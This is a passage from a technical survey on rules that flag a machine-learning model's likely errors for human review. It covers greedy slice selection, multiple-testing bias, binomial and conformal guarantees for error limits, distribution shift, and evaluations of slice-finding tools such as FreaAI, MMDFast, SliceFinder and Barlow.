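The set-cover method is a greedy search, because it always adds the slice that looks best at that moment. In the simplest version of this problem, a rule may contain at most k slices and should cover as many errors as possible. A well-known result is that greedy search then covers at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the errors that the best k slices would cover. This fraction is 67% for five slices and never falls below about 63%.

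For the proof, suppose the best k slices together cover E errors. If the greedy search has covered C errors so far, those k slices contain at least E − C errors that it has not yet covered. At least one of them must therefore contain (E − C)/k or more new errors, and the greedy search picks a slice with at least as many. Each step thus leaves a shortfall from E of at most (1 − 1/k) times the previous one, so after k steps the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of E.

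This guarantee assumes a limit on the number of slices, while an attention rule has a limit on the number of flagged cases. A greedy search by ratio can do very badly under that kind of limit. Suppose the limit is 100 cases, one slice consists of a single error, and a separate slice of 100 cases contains 60 errors. The search takes the single error first because its ratio is infinite, then has no room for the large slice, so it finds one error instead of 60. If the slices don't overlap, a simple fix is to compare the greedy rule with the best single slice and keep the better one, which has a proven but weaker guarantee.

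The repair stops working when slices overlap, because the number of cases a rule covers is the size of the slices' union, not the sum of their sizes. Suppose a rule can cover at most 100 cases. Eight slices share the same 60 correct cases, and each adds five different errors. One of these slices alone has 5 errors in 65 cases, or 0.083 errors per correct case, while all eight together have 40 errors in 100 cases. Five other slices don't overlap, and each has 2 errors and 18 correct cases, or 0.11 errors per correct case. The greedy search takes these five and ends with 10 errors in 100 cases. It never takes any of the overlapping slices, because the first would add 65 cases, even though each one after it would add only its 5 errors. The repair doesn't help, because the best single slice has only 5 errors. With larger numbers, the gap between the greedy result and the best possible one can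 be arbitrarily large.

Examples like this are contrived, and greedy rules may come close to the best choice on most real tables. But the 63% guarantee doesn't apply to the set-cover method for attention rules, and Ackerman and colleagues don't claim one. Even a perfect search would find only the rule that works best on the build data.

### Why the build data flatter a rule

Suppose a model has no weak spots and is wrong on 5% of every kind of case. The build data has 1,000 cases with 50 errors, and an analyst divides it into 50 slices of 20 cases each. The average slice has one error, but by chance a few have three or four. If the analyst flags the five worst slices, the attention set contains about 14 errors in 100 cases. On the build data, the rule seems to cover 28% of the errors, and correcting them would bring the error rate down to 3.6%. On new cases, the rule is no better than flagging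 10% of cases at random, so it covers 10% of the errors, and correcting them would bring the error rate down to only 4.5%.

A real search has far more chances to flag a slice by luck. If the model had no weak spots and each of the 377 trees that *FreaAI* fits to the Adult table produced one slice without using the errors, a threshold of 0.01 would still let through about four slices. With the 3,682 trees for a table with 28 features, it would let through about 37. The true numbers are likely to be higher, since the trees do use the errors and a tree can produce several slices.

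*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives 1 − (1 − δ)^N as the probability of at least one false finding in N independent tests at level δ when there is nothing real to find. For 377 tests at level 0.01, that is about 98%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests. It also works for overlapping slices, although it is then stricter than necessary.

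On a large dataset, the strongest slices easily pass this correction. The capital-gain slice on Adult has a p-value of about 0.000004, well below 0.01 / 377 = 0.000027. On the small German credit dataset, FreaAI's interval method proposed 80 slices. Two of those that passed without correction, the four people aged 21 and the seven people aged 22, had reported p-values of 0.038 and 0.045. Both would fail a corrected threshold of 0.05 / 80, or about 0.0006. The IBM team left such corrections to later work and noted that they may have to account for slices that share features.

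Correcting the p-values removes false slices but doesn't correct the scores of the true ones. A slice with a true error rate of 20% is more likely to enter a rule if its error rate in the build data happens to be 30%. The weakness is real, but its measured concentration is then too high. Ackerman and colleagues found that their slice rules covered more errors in the build data than in the evaluation data.

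### Certifying a frozen rule

To avoid this problem, the team can stop changing the rule and then test it on cases that weren't used to make it. If the business plans to remove flagged cases, the team draws a random sample of fresh unflagged cases, gets their true labels, and counts the model's errors. The sample gives an exact upper bound on the error rate without assuming anything about how the errors are distributed over the features.

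Let m be the number of sampled cases and k the number of errors among them. The bound is the error rate b for which

Σ C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true rate is b. With δ = 0.05, any true rate above b would produce k or fewer errors less than 5% of the time. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than b.

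Suppose the limit is 3%. A sample of 500 unflagged cases with 10 errors has an error rate of 2%, but the upper bound is 3.4%, so the rule fails. A sample of 1,000 with 20 errors has the same rate, but its upper bound is 2.9%, so the rule passes. With 21 errors, the bound would be just over 3%. With no errors, 99 cases would be enough for the rule to pass.

A good rule can fail this test by chance. If the true error rate among unflagged cases is 2%, the rule passes only about 56% of the time with a sample of 1,000. With 2,000 cases, the team can accept up to 47 errors, and the rule passes about 88% of the time. The team needs more labels the closer the true rate is to the limit. A rule with a true rate of 3.2% should fail, however well it did on the build data.

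If people review the flagged cases, the team should sample after review from all the labels the business acts on, and apply the same formula. A sample of only unflagged cases would miss the reviewers' mistakes. Someone other than the original reviewer has to determine the true labels.

The condition that the test data be fresh is easy to break. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) describes correctors that accept or reject a classifier's answers. A corrector turns the numbers inside the network into one score for each label, and rejects the answer if the score is below a cut-off. The paper proves lower bounds on the share of errors the corrector rejects and the share of correct answers it accepts. The proof holds only if nobody uses the test cases to choose the scores.

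Tyukin and colleagues tried this on images of broken Roman pottery from five types of vessel. Labelled images were scarce, so they used the same ones to choose the scores and to compute the bounds, which they acknowledge departs from the theorem. For two types, the bounds implied that the corrector would accept at most 39% and 46% of the classifier's errors. On the test images it accepted 7 of 12 (58%) and 11 of 15 (73%). They attribute this to the small number of test errors. But if the true share were 46%, the corrector would accept 11 or more of 15 errors only about 3% of the time. With five types to check, chance could still explain the result, but reusing the data is an equally plausible cause.

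The pottery results also show that a bound on the errors caught does not limit the error rate among the answers accepted. The classifier was wrong on about 58% of the 887 test images. The corrector rejected its answers on 730 of them, so a business in this position would hand 82% of its work to people. Of the 157 answers the corrector accepted, 49 were wrong, an error rate of 31%.

### Guarantees for a rule chosen from several

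A team usually wants to test more than one rule to find the smallest attention set that keeps the error rate within the limit. Each extra rule it tries on the fresh data brings back the problem of multiple tests. Several methods deal with this by providing a guarantee that accounts for the search.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, take a trained classifier, a confidence score, a limit on the error rate and a set of labelled cases. Their algorithm looks for the lowest confidence threshold that meets the limit. It tries a threshold in the middle of the range, computes the exact binomial bound on the error rate for the cases above it, and moves down if the bound is within the limit or up if it isn't. With 5,000 cases this takes 13 steps. Each step uses 1/13 of δ, the total allowed probability of failure, so the guarantee holds for all 13 thresholds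 at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among the accepted cases is within the limit. The method assumes that the labelled cases and the new ones are independent draws from the same population.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. The network was wrong on 6.5% of the images, and they allowed a 0.1% probability of failure.

| Limit on the error rate | Images set aside | Error rate among the rest |
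|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 4.86% |
| 4% | 6.8% | 3.80% |
| 3% | 10.3% | 2.61% |
| 2% | 15.3% | 1.49% |
| 1% | 21.4% | 0.92% |

All the error rates in the last column, measured on separate test images, are within the limit. Each further percentage point cut from the error rate requires setting aside more images than the one before, as Chow's theory predicts. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, guaranteeing an error rate of 2% required setting aside about 40% of the images. An answer there counted as right if the true label was among the network's top five.

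The guarantee holds for any score, though with a bad score the business will have to set aside more cases. The score therefore doesn't have to be the model's confidence. An ordered list of slices from the build data also ranks cases, from those in the first slice to those in no slice, so a team could use the same method to decide how many slices the rule needs.

*Learn then Test* (2021) generalises the idea to any list of settings. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that the error rate is above the limit. The method computes a p-value for each hypothesis from the fresh data and corrects for the number of tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes is within the limit. This holds whether the error rate rises or falls from one setting to the next.

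*A Gentle Introduction* describes fixed-sequence testing, a less strict correction than Bonferroni for tests that have a natural order. Suppose a rule has eight slices in a fixed order. The team first tests the full rule, then the rule without its last slice, and so on, each at the 5% level, until a rule fails. It can use the smallest rule that passed. Bonferroni would require each of the eight tests to pass at 0.6%. But if the full rule fails, the team has to stop without testing the smaller ones.

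The formula for the p-value matters a great deal when errors are rare. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) lists a common choice, based on Hoeffding's inequality:

p = exp(−2m × (limit − observed error rate)²).

The Hoeffding formula applies when the observed error rate is below the limit. For 20 errors in 1,000 cases and a limit of 3%, it gives p = 0.82, which is no evidence that the true rate is below the limit. The exact binomial calculation gives about 0.03. At the same observed rate of 2%, the Hoeffding p-value would fall to 0.05 only with nearly 15,000 labelled cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv chose the exact bound because it is tighter.

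*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a weaker guarantee that needs fewer labels. It assigns each case a loss, which here is 1 if the model is wrong and the case is unflagged, and 0 otherwise. As the rule grows, this loss can only stay the same or fall. Using n fresh cases from the whole stream, the method picks the smallest rule for which (number of unflagged errors + 1) / (n + 1) is within the limit. For 1,000 cases and a limit of 3%, that allows 29 errors, compared with 20 under the exact binomial test. The expected loss on a new case is then at most 3%. The cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, which is slightly less strict than independence.

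The expected error rate is an average over both the new case and the labelled data that determined the rule, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many teams used the method, their error rates would average 3% or less, but a particular team could draw a lucky sample and get a rule that leaves an error rate of 3.5%. This may be acceptable to a company with hundreds of models, but a business that has promised one customer 3% on one model needs the other kind of guarantee.

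Attention rules can also violate the theorem's condition that the loss never rises as the rule grows. With real reviewers, the loss can rise because flagging more cases gives them more correct labels to overturn. The error rate among unflagged cases can also rise if the rule adds a slice with a lower error rate than the cases left unflagged. Two papers extend the theory to such losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives its guarantee from stability, roughly how little the chosen setting depends on any single labelled case. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the expected loss may exceed the limit by a term of order √(log m / n), for m candidate settings and n labelled cases. With 100 settings and 1,000 cases, that expression is 0.068 before any constant factor. An excess of that size would be more than twice the 3% limit, so this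 guarantee is of little use to a business with a low limit unless it has very many labels.

A more basic difficulty is that *Conformal Risk Control* requires a setting whose loss is certain to be within the limit. For attention rules that setting is "flag everything", which a budget of 10% rules out. If no rule within the budget meets the limit, no statistical method can produce one. *Learn then Test* and the exact binomial test can still be used under a budget, because they allow for the result that no rule passes. In that case the business has to allow more reviews, accept a higher error rate or get a better model.

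### When the incoming cases change

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Suppose 90% of a bank's unflagged cases come from established customers, on whom the model errs 1% of the time, and 10% come from new customers, on whom it errs 11% of the time. The overall error rate is 2%, and a sample of 1,000 cases with 20 errors certifies the rule for a limit of 3%. An advertising campaign then raises new customers' share of unflagged cases to 30%, which raises the overall error rate to 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 11% = 4%. The model and the rule haven't changed, and the rule may flag no more cases than before, so the bank may get no warning.

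The error rates within the groups can also change, for instance if fraudsters learn which applications escape review. Retraining the model changes them too, since the new model makes different errors, which the old certificate doesn't cover.

Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) considers a model that also receives cases from outside its training population. It constructs examples in which the best rule accepts every case while Chow's rule, computed from the training population, rejects them all, and others in which the reverse happens.

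*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that exchangeability may not hold in practice and develops a version of the method for such data. But no calculation on old labels can detect an arbitrary change in the error rate of new cases. To keep its certificate valid, a business has to label a new sample from time to time, which adds to the work the rule requires. If the business handles 10,000 cases a month and its rule flags 9.9% of them, people review 990 cases. A monthly test with 1,000 fresh labels roughly doubles that work.

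## Tests on public datasets of business and other records

A team has to decide whether slice rules are worth building well before it can test a finished rule against an error limit on fresh cases. Public datasets make it easy to compare slice rules with a confidence threshold, because anyone can train a model on the data, hold back some of the labelled cases, and count how many errors each rule catches among them.

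### Four datasets and six ways of flagging

Ackerman and colleagues used four tables from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection. On Adult, a table of census data, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. On credit-card data from October 2005, during a financial crisis, it predicts which customers of a Taiwanese bank will default on a payment. On simulated data from an electrical grid, it predicts whether the grid is stable. On the Avila Bible data, it predicts which copyist wrote a page.

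Every model was a random forest. The team randomly split each table ten times into 70% training data, 15% build data and 15% evaluation data. At budgets of up to 20%, they used each set of build data to form rules in six ways: set cover, rank order, slices in random order, a confidence threshold, worst-label filtering and a random draw of cases. They then applied the same rules to the evaluation data. Worst-label filtering can't run on live cases, so it hardly counts as a competitor.

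The record counts and base error rates below come from the experiment, and the other columns are calculated from them. The last two columns assume that a business wants an error rate of 3% and that its reviewers make no mistakes.

| Dataset | Records | Base error rate | Errors in the build data | Error coverage needed to reach 3% | Highest possible coverage with a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
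| Credit-card default | 30,000 | 19% | about 855 | 84% | 53% |
| Adult | 48,842 | 15% | about 1,100 | 80% | 67% |
| Electrical grid | 10,000 | 12% | about 180 | 75% | 83% |
| Avila Bible | 21,867 | 3% | about 98 | none | 100% |

On the credit-card and Adult data, no rule with a 10% budget can bring the error rate down to 3%. The model makes more errors than the reviewers have time to look at, so even a rule that flagged only errors would miss too many of them. On the grid data, a rule could in principle reach 3%, but 90% of the cases it flagged would have to be errors.

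With the budget doubled to 20%, meeting a 3% limit on Adult would require 60% of the flagged cases to be errors, and the slices that FreaAI found there are far below that. Perfect review of the slice of long-hours workers aged 33 to 64, which contains 35% of the errors and 21% of the cases, would lower the error rate from 15% to just under 10%. A business with a 3% limit would need to improve its model before working on the rule.

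### How the experiment scored the rules

Ackerman and colleagues scored each flagging method by three measures, all based on error coverage. They did not set an error limit.

The main one is the area under the coverage curve. The curve plots error coverage against the share of cases flagged, and it rises in steps because a rule grows by whole slices. The area is

Σ coverage at budget i × (share flagged at budget i + 1 − share flagged at budget i) / largest share flagged.

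In the paper's toy example, the rule covers 26% of the errors when it flags 3.7% of the cases, and 42% when it flags 9.9%. With those two budgets, the area is 0.26 × (0.099 − 0.037) / 0.099, or about 0.16. Coverage counts as zero at budgets below the smallest rule, so a method scores higher if it can form a rule at a very small budget. With budgets one percentage point apart up to 20%, a random draw scores about 0.095. A perfect rule would score about 0.6 on Adult and 0.9 on Avila, because Avila's few errors fit into a small budget. An area of 0.5 would therefore be a much better result on Adult than on Avila.

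Another measure of the gap between build and evaluation coverage is the sum of their squared differences over all budgets, divided by the sum of the squared build coverages. Lower is better. If coverage falls by a fifth at every budget, say from 50% to 40%, the result is 0.2², or 0.04. The measure does not account for how many cases the rule flags. A rule that flags 10% of the build data and 15% of the evaluation data gets a perfect score of 0 if its coverage stays the same, even though reviewers have 50% more work.

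The remaining measure is the variance of build coverage across the ten splits, calculated at each budget and then averaged over the budgets. Low variance is reassuring only if the coverage reflects real patterns, because a method that fits chance patterns about equally well in every split will also have low variance.

To get one number per method, Ackerman and colleagues used TOPSIS, a standard technique for ranking options on several criteria. It puts the measures on a common scale and weights them, here 0.6 for the area, 0.2 for the gap and 0.2 for the variation. It then imagines an ideal option that has the best value found on every measure, and a worst option that has the worst values. The score is

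distance from the worst option / (distance from the worst option + distance from the ideal option),

which lies between 0 and 1. Since the area and the variation both come from the build data, 80% of the weight goes to performance on the very cases that the team used to learn the rules.

### Do slice rules beat a confidence threshold?

In their abstract, Ackerman and colleagues claim that slice rules outperform several common baselines, including the confidence threshold. On the combored score, this is true of all three slice methods on three of the four datasets (Adult, credit-card and grid). The team names set cover as the most successful method overall.

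The comparison on build data is unfair, though, because slice methods use the build errors to choose their cases, while a threshold uses only the model's confidence. This can inflate build coverage for slice methods but not for a threshold. Suppose a slice rule covers 50% of the errors in the build data and 40% in the evaluation data, while a threshold covers 42% in both (invented numbers). The threshold is the better tool, but the slice rule leads by eight points on build coverage, the measure with the most weight. The gap measure would offset some of that lead, and the final order would depend on how the other methods in the comparison did.

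The advantage was smaller on the evaluation data, which are what a business should care about. On Adult, the set-cover and rank-order curves were well above the others on the build data but closer to them on the evaluation data. Across the datasets, the slice methods' areas also became more similar to those of the other methods. Ackerman and colleagues say that the slice rules generalised poorly and suspect that they were too specific to the build cases. Theory likewise predicts that any rule chosen from thousands of candidates will look better on the data used to choose it than on new data.

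Slices in random order beat the threshold on the combined score, even though this method makes no attempt to choose good slices. This may mean that the individual slices already contain most of the useful information and that clever selection adds little. But FreaAI found every slice by searching for build errors, so the score may instead be higher for anything fitted to those errors. The combined score can't distinguish between the two explanations.

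The ranking was different on Avila, where the confidence threshold and the random-order slices appeared to do better than the rest. Ackerman and colleagues treat this dataset as an anomaly for two reasons. First, specialists had designed its features carefully for this task, so the model is more accurate and more confident. Second, the model makes too few errors for the slices to carry over to new cases. With only about 98 errors in the build data, set cover can easily choose slices because of a few chance errors.

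Calling Avila an anomaly seems too generous to the method. Its model is the only one of the four with an error rate already near a limit a business might promise, and any good model will make few errors for the method to learn from. A team could compensate by collecting more build data, but at a 3% error rate it would need almost 37,000 labelled cases to get as many errors as the Adult build data contain.

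A threshold may do well on tables with two labels because many errors there are close calls, such as people whose features make an income above $50,000 about as likely as not. A random forest usually has low confidence in its predictions for such people, and a slice of long-hours, middle-aged workers will also contain many of them. The two methods may therefore flag many of the same cases. Ackerman and colleagues don't report how many errors only the slice rule found, which would be the most helpful number because it would show how many more errors a team could catch by adding slices to a threshold.

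The results also include no remaining error rates, and the experiment did not test any of the uses for an attention set. It gives decent evidence that slices with unusually many errors exist in real tables, but only weak evidence that these slices beat a confidence threshold on new cases.

### The workload behind MMDFast's scores

In 2025, Eberlein and colleagues ran a larger test comparing MMDFast, which builds rules from small trees on three features, with MMD, the older and slower beam search. They again used random forests, on eleven datasets. They split each dataset into fifths, tested on each fifth after training on the other four, and did this five times. They report the median results of the 25 runs for each dataset.

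MMDFast had a significantly higher F1 score (the harmonic mean of concentration and coverage) than MMD on ten of the eleven datasets. On the heart-failure data it scored 0.588 against 0.600 for MMD, a difference that means little with 300 patients. MMDFast took between 0.4 and 12.4 seconds per dataset, while MMD took between 54 seconds and 38 minutes.

The better rules seem to come from the trees. When Eberlein and colleagues kept MMD's search but limited it to the three most important features, it ran 1.5 to 9.8 times faster, but its rules were better on only two datasets, worse on one, and not significantly different on the other eight. They also report that early trials showed the trees need the feature selection too.

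Oddly, the rules are described as being learned on the model's own training set. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires separate data for finding slices, because the few mistakes that deep learning models make on their training data carry much less information about new cases. This doesn't inflate the reported scores, since they come from the test cases. Rules learned from separate build data might even do better.

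An F1 score is a poor guide to workload. As explained earlier, the share of cases a rule flags is error coverage × base error rate / error concentration. Dividing coverage by concentration therefore gives the number of flagged cases per model error, including errors the rule misses. The table applies this to the median results for MMDFast. The last column gives the base error rate at which the rule would use up a budget of 10%.

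| Dataset | Records | Error concentration | Error coverage | Flagged cases per model error | Base error rate that uses up a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 300 | 57.7% | 65.2% | 1.1 | 8.8% |
| Bank marketing | 6,797 | 38.5% | 64.3% | 1.7 | 6.0% |
| Merge conflicts, Ruby | 40,129 | 34.9% | 62.5% | 1.8 | 5.6% |
| Merge conflicts, Python | 50,342 | 34.4% | 62.4% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
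| Merge conflicts, PHP | 49,453 | 32.6% | 66.4% | 2.0 | 4.9% |
| Water potability | 5,940 | 40.3% | 82.1% | 2.0 | 4.9% |
| Job change | 5,748 | 32.2% | 68.7% | 2.1 | 4.7% |
| Merge conflicts, Java | 26,699 | 30.0% | 69.4% | 2.3 | 4.3% |
| Spam email | 9,000 | 35.5% | 83.5% | 2.4 | 4.3% |
| Bug-report closing time | 1,481 | 27.8% | 66.5% | 2.4 | 4.2% |
| Hotel bookings | 7,135 | 20.3% | 85.0% | 4.2 | 2.4% |

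Most of these rules fit a 10% budget only if the model is wrong on less than about 5% of cases. At an error rate of 15%, as on Adult, nine of the eleven rules would flag between 25% and 36% of all cases, and the hotel rule would flag 63%. The hotel rule selects bookings with a lead time of 8 to 228 days, which Eberlein and colleagues describe as a broad mid-range. Its 85% coverage is less impressive given how many bookings that range must include.

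MMDFast's stopping rule contributes to the problem because it depends on a coverage target, not a budget. If the last condition is broad, the rule overshoots the target and reviewers do the extra work.

Eberlein and colleagues give an accuracy figure for only one task, Python merge conflicts, where they put the accuracy of sophisticated models at around 95%. The method does well at that accuracy. With a base error rate of 5%, the MMDFast rule flags about 9.1% of merges, which is just within the budget, and a reviewer reads roughly three flagged merges for each error found. A perfect reviewer would bring the error rate down to 1.9%. The invented reviewer from the previous section, who catches 80% of flagged errors and overturns 5% of correct labels, would bring it down to about 2.8%. MMD's rule would flag 14% of merges and leave an error rate of 2.6% even after perfect review, so reviewers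 would do more work and remove fewer errors.

This is the most favorable public result for holding a 3% limit within a 10% budget, but it depends on a rounded accuracy figure that may not apply to the forests in the test. If the forests were wrong on 6% of merges, the rule would flag 10.9%.

The evaluation compares MMDFast only with MMD. It omits the comparison that matters most for choosing between methods, which is between rules and scores for individual cases. Each random forest could have supplied a confidence for every case with no extra work. The second forest, which MMDFast uses only to rank features, could also score new cases by their chance of error. Testing it alongside the rules would have shown how many errors a team misses by using a condition that people can read instead of a score.

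### Comparisons between slice finders

FreaAI and MMDFast are two of many tools that search for weak slices, but there is little research on which tool finds the best ones. One difficulty is that nobody knows the true weak slices of a real dataset. Chung and colleagues, who built the SliceFinder tool, got around this by creating weak slices themselves. They picked slices at random, each defined by one or two feature values, and flipped each label in them with 50% probability, so that no model could do better than chance there.

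They then compared lattice search, which checks combinations of conditions and allows slices to overlap, with a single decision tree and with clustering. Lattice search located the planted slices more accurately than the tree, because a single tree can't return overlapping slices. This finding applies less to FreaAI, whose many trees produce plenty of overlapping slices. The planted slices also had exactly the form that lattice search looks for, but real weak spots may depend on three features or on something nobody recorded.

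*Representation Bias in Data* (2022), a survey, describes a later tool, SliceLine, as an exact method that finds the real top slices by its own score, which none of the SliceFinder searches can guarantee. But even an exact search finds only the worst slices in the data at hand, and the worst slice in a sample may be an accident. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI*, by Godfrey, Golab and colleagues (2025), gives an example with 16 loan applicants, in which the model is wrong about three, all of them men. Accuracy is 67% for the nine men and 100% for the seven women, but if the three errors had fallen on applicants at random, all three would have been men 15% of the time. According to the paper's overview, SliceFinder requires slices to be statistically significant, while SliceLine requires only a minimum size and then lists the top ones. The paper describes a dozen such methods but doesn't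 run them against each other.

*A Reproducibility Study of Subgroup Discovery Algorithms* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2024) directly compares algorithms for general subgroup discovery, the search for groups of records that differ from the rest in some respect. It tests two recent algorithms, SuRF and DivExplorer, against PRIM, a method from the 1990s. PRIM begins with all the data and repeatedly peels a thin strip off the edge of one feature's range, much like FreaAI's shrinking intervals. It was more accurate and faster than both newer algorithms, so a team has no good reason to pick a slice finder because it is new. The paper concludes that the field still needs a thorough evaluation to find out which methods are best. Its tests were about finding single interesting groups, so they don't show which tool would give the best union of slices under a budget.

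How a team checks its slices may matter more than which tool finds them. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), on clinical risk models, warns that trees can produce small, very specific groups whose estimates are unstable and less reproducible across data splits. It recommends repeating the analysis while leaving out more and more of the smallest groups, and describes how to check each group's estimate on independent data. Nobody has reported repeating the analysis this way for attention rules, which would show whether a larger minimum slice size closes the gap between build and evaluation coverage.

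In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) use a stricter protocol than the 2023 experiment. They split each dataset into four equal parts for training the model, searching for weak groups, testing the groups' significance and evaluating the results. To test a group, they draw 1,000 random sets with the same size and mix of labels, and count how often the model does at least as badly on them. They then correct for the number of groups tested, using a method that remains valid when groups overlap.

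Keeping the mix of labels fixed is a useful precaution, since a model can look better or worse on a group merely because the labels there are more or less evenly balanced. It helps a developer tell whether the model itself is unusually weak in that group, but a reviewer doesn't need to know this. If the model is wrong on half the cases in a group because their outcomes are close to random given the model's inputs, those cases are still worth checking, provided the reviewer has information the model lacks. The protocol also leaves less data for each step. A table with 10,000 records provides 2,500 per step, and a model with a 3% error rate would make about 75 errors in the part used for the search.

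### Confidence scores on tables

The threshold in the 2023 experiment used the simplest score, the model's own confidence. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) calls this score the traditional baseline for deciding which predictions to accept and notes that it can be overconfident. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists several better scores, including those from deep ensembles, which train the same network several times from different starting points. A slice rule that beats the model's own confidence may not beat these scores. For random forests, the difference between the better scores and the model's own confidence may be small, because a forest's confidence is already an average over many trees.

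Newer models could shift the comparison in favour of slices. *High Performance, Low Reliability* (2026) tested eleven models on 112 tabular datasets, with 15 random seeds. The models included tabular foundation models, which are networks already trained on large numbers of tables, and gradient-boosted trees, which many businesses use. The study measured how well each model ranks cases by class. It also converted the outputs into sets of plausible labels and checked how reliably sets of different sizes contained the true label. A model that often gives small sets without the true label is making confident mistakes.

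The foundation models ranked cases best but were less reliable on the datasets. The foundation model TabPFN scored 0.874 for ranking and 0.517 for reliability, while the boosted-tree model XGBoost scored 0.862 and 0.540. Both differences are smaller than the reported spreads of about 0.02 for ranking and 0.07 for reliability. Still, a threshold misses confident mistakes, which a slice rule might catch. A bank that replaces its boosted trees with a foundation model could get fewer errors overall but a confidence score that is worse at identifying them.

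The study didn't measure how many errors a confidence threshold finds when it flags a given number of cases, so this remains a guess. An experiment could test it by learning slice rules on build data for each kind of model, setting a confidence threshold that flags exactly as many evaluation cases as the rules do, and counting the errors caught by only the rules, only the threshold, and both.

### From a public table to a business

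Random splits of one table are the most favourable conditions for testing an attention rule, because the build and evaluation cases come from the same months, the same group of customers and the same recording system. A business has to learn its rule from last year's cases and use it on next year's. The Taiwanese data cover a bank in the middle of a crisis, and a rule that works on other customers from the same month could easily fail once the crisis is over. A good result on a random split therefore only justifies a harder test, but a disappointing one is quite informative, because the rule is unlikely to do better when conditions change.

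Public tables also come with a true label for every record. In many businesses, labels arrive late or only for some cases. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so its build data may contain no examples of mistaken rejections, in which case no learner can find a slice of them.

Public datasets also don't include the people who would review flagged cases. *READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in companies, argues that the share of cases a system hands to people can't show whether a deployment is acceptable, because it doesn't measure what happens to those cases afterwards. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses the cost of a review and the expert's error rate to calculate when handing over a case is worthwhile. A company has to measure both on its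 own staff. Flagged cases may also be harder than average for reviewers for the same reason they are harder for the model, in which case a catch rate measured on ordinary cases will be too high.

A company with a year of labelled records can test the rule under conditions closer to its own by replaying the records in order. It learns the rule from the first six months, applies it unchanged to each later month, and compares it with a confidence threshold that flags the same number of cases. The monthly results would show how much review work the rule creates, how many errors it finds that the threshold misses, and how long the rule lasts before the team has to relearn it.

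## Tests on text, images and language-model output

A rule learner can search a table of bank customers directly because the table already has columns such as age and account type. For comments and photographs, someone has to create useful columns first, because a condition on a single character or pixel rarely describes anything a person would recognise.

The choice of columns also determines whether a rule can limit errors after the model is deployed. If software can compute every column from the input and the model's output, the rule can flag a new case before anyone knows its true label. Many methods for text and images instead sort known errors into groups. Developers can use those groups to repair the model, but the groups alone don't prevent new errors.

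### Making columns for text and images

The easiest columns to produce are properties that a short program can measure, such as the length of a text or the contrast of an image (how widely its pixels differ in brightness). For example, a program can calculate the top speed from a GPS trace, which is a list of positions and times. If a model labels a trace "walking" and the top speed is 40 km/h, the label is almost certainly wrong.

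In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) examined how people slice text in the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing model evaluations. They found 17 slicing criteria, used 282 times in total. Text length accounted for 61 of these uses. Almost all the others relied on existing labels or simple programs, and only three, which all sliced by topic, needed a machine learning model.

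Simple programs, such as keyword searches, miss many relevant examples. Suppose a developer suspects that a toxicity classifier wrongly marks harmless comments about Muslims as toxic. A search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. Yang and colleagues built SemSlicer, a tool that turns the criterion "Muslim" into a yes-or-no question, adds a few example answers, and has a language model answer the question for every comment. The answers form a new column in the dataset.

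This column doesn't depend on the true label, so a rule could use it on new comments. But SemSlicer is for checking suspicions the developer already has, and it doesn't search for criteria. To learn a rule, a team could write 30 criteria and apply them to 10,000 labelled comments, which would take 300,000 answers from the language model. A finished rule that used two criteria would need only 20,000 answers for the next 10,000 comments. The language model's mistakes would become mistakes in the rule. If it failed to recognise a third of the relevant comments, the rule would miss about a third of the errors in that slice.

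Columns can also come from inside a neural network. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called Barlow. It passes each image through a network trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because people can interpret the internal features of such networks more easily. The numbers in the network's second-to-last layer become the columns. Barlow keeps the 20 columns that are most informative about the examined model's errors and fits a decision tree with at most three levels. To work out what a column measures, a person looks at the images with the highest values, at heatmaps of the relevant areas, and at versions of the images in which software has exaggerated the feature.

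In one case, the examined model was wrong on 30.9% of images of purses. Among those where a particular feature was below a cut-off, the error rate was 41.8%, and they accounted for 64% of the errors. Judging by the pictures, the feature seems to respond to buckles, so the model seems to rely too much on buckles to recognise a purse. An engineer can act on that, but the rule would be an inefficient way to choose images for review, because it would flag about 47% of the purse images, and errors are only 1.35 times as common among those as among all purses.

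The purse rule also can't be used on new images, because it applies only to images whose true label is "purse", and the true label of a new image is unknown. Barlow can instead group images by the model's predicted label, which is available for new images, but Singla and colleagues state that their explanations are meant to guide engineers, not to predict failures.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes errors using named concepts, such as "lake background", so nobody has to guess what a feature means. It uses a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts whether each concept is present and then computes the label from those predictions alone. For each misclassified image, *CB-SLICE* sets one concept at a time to present or absent and measures how much the label probabilities change. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect, groups the errors by the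 model's predictions for those concepts, and lists the concepts that best characterise each group.

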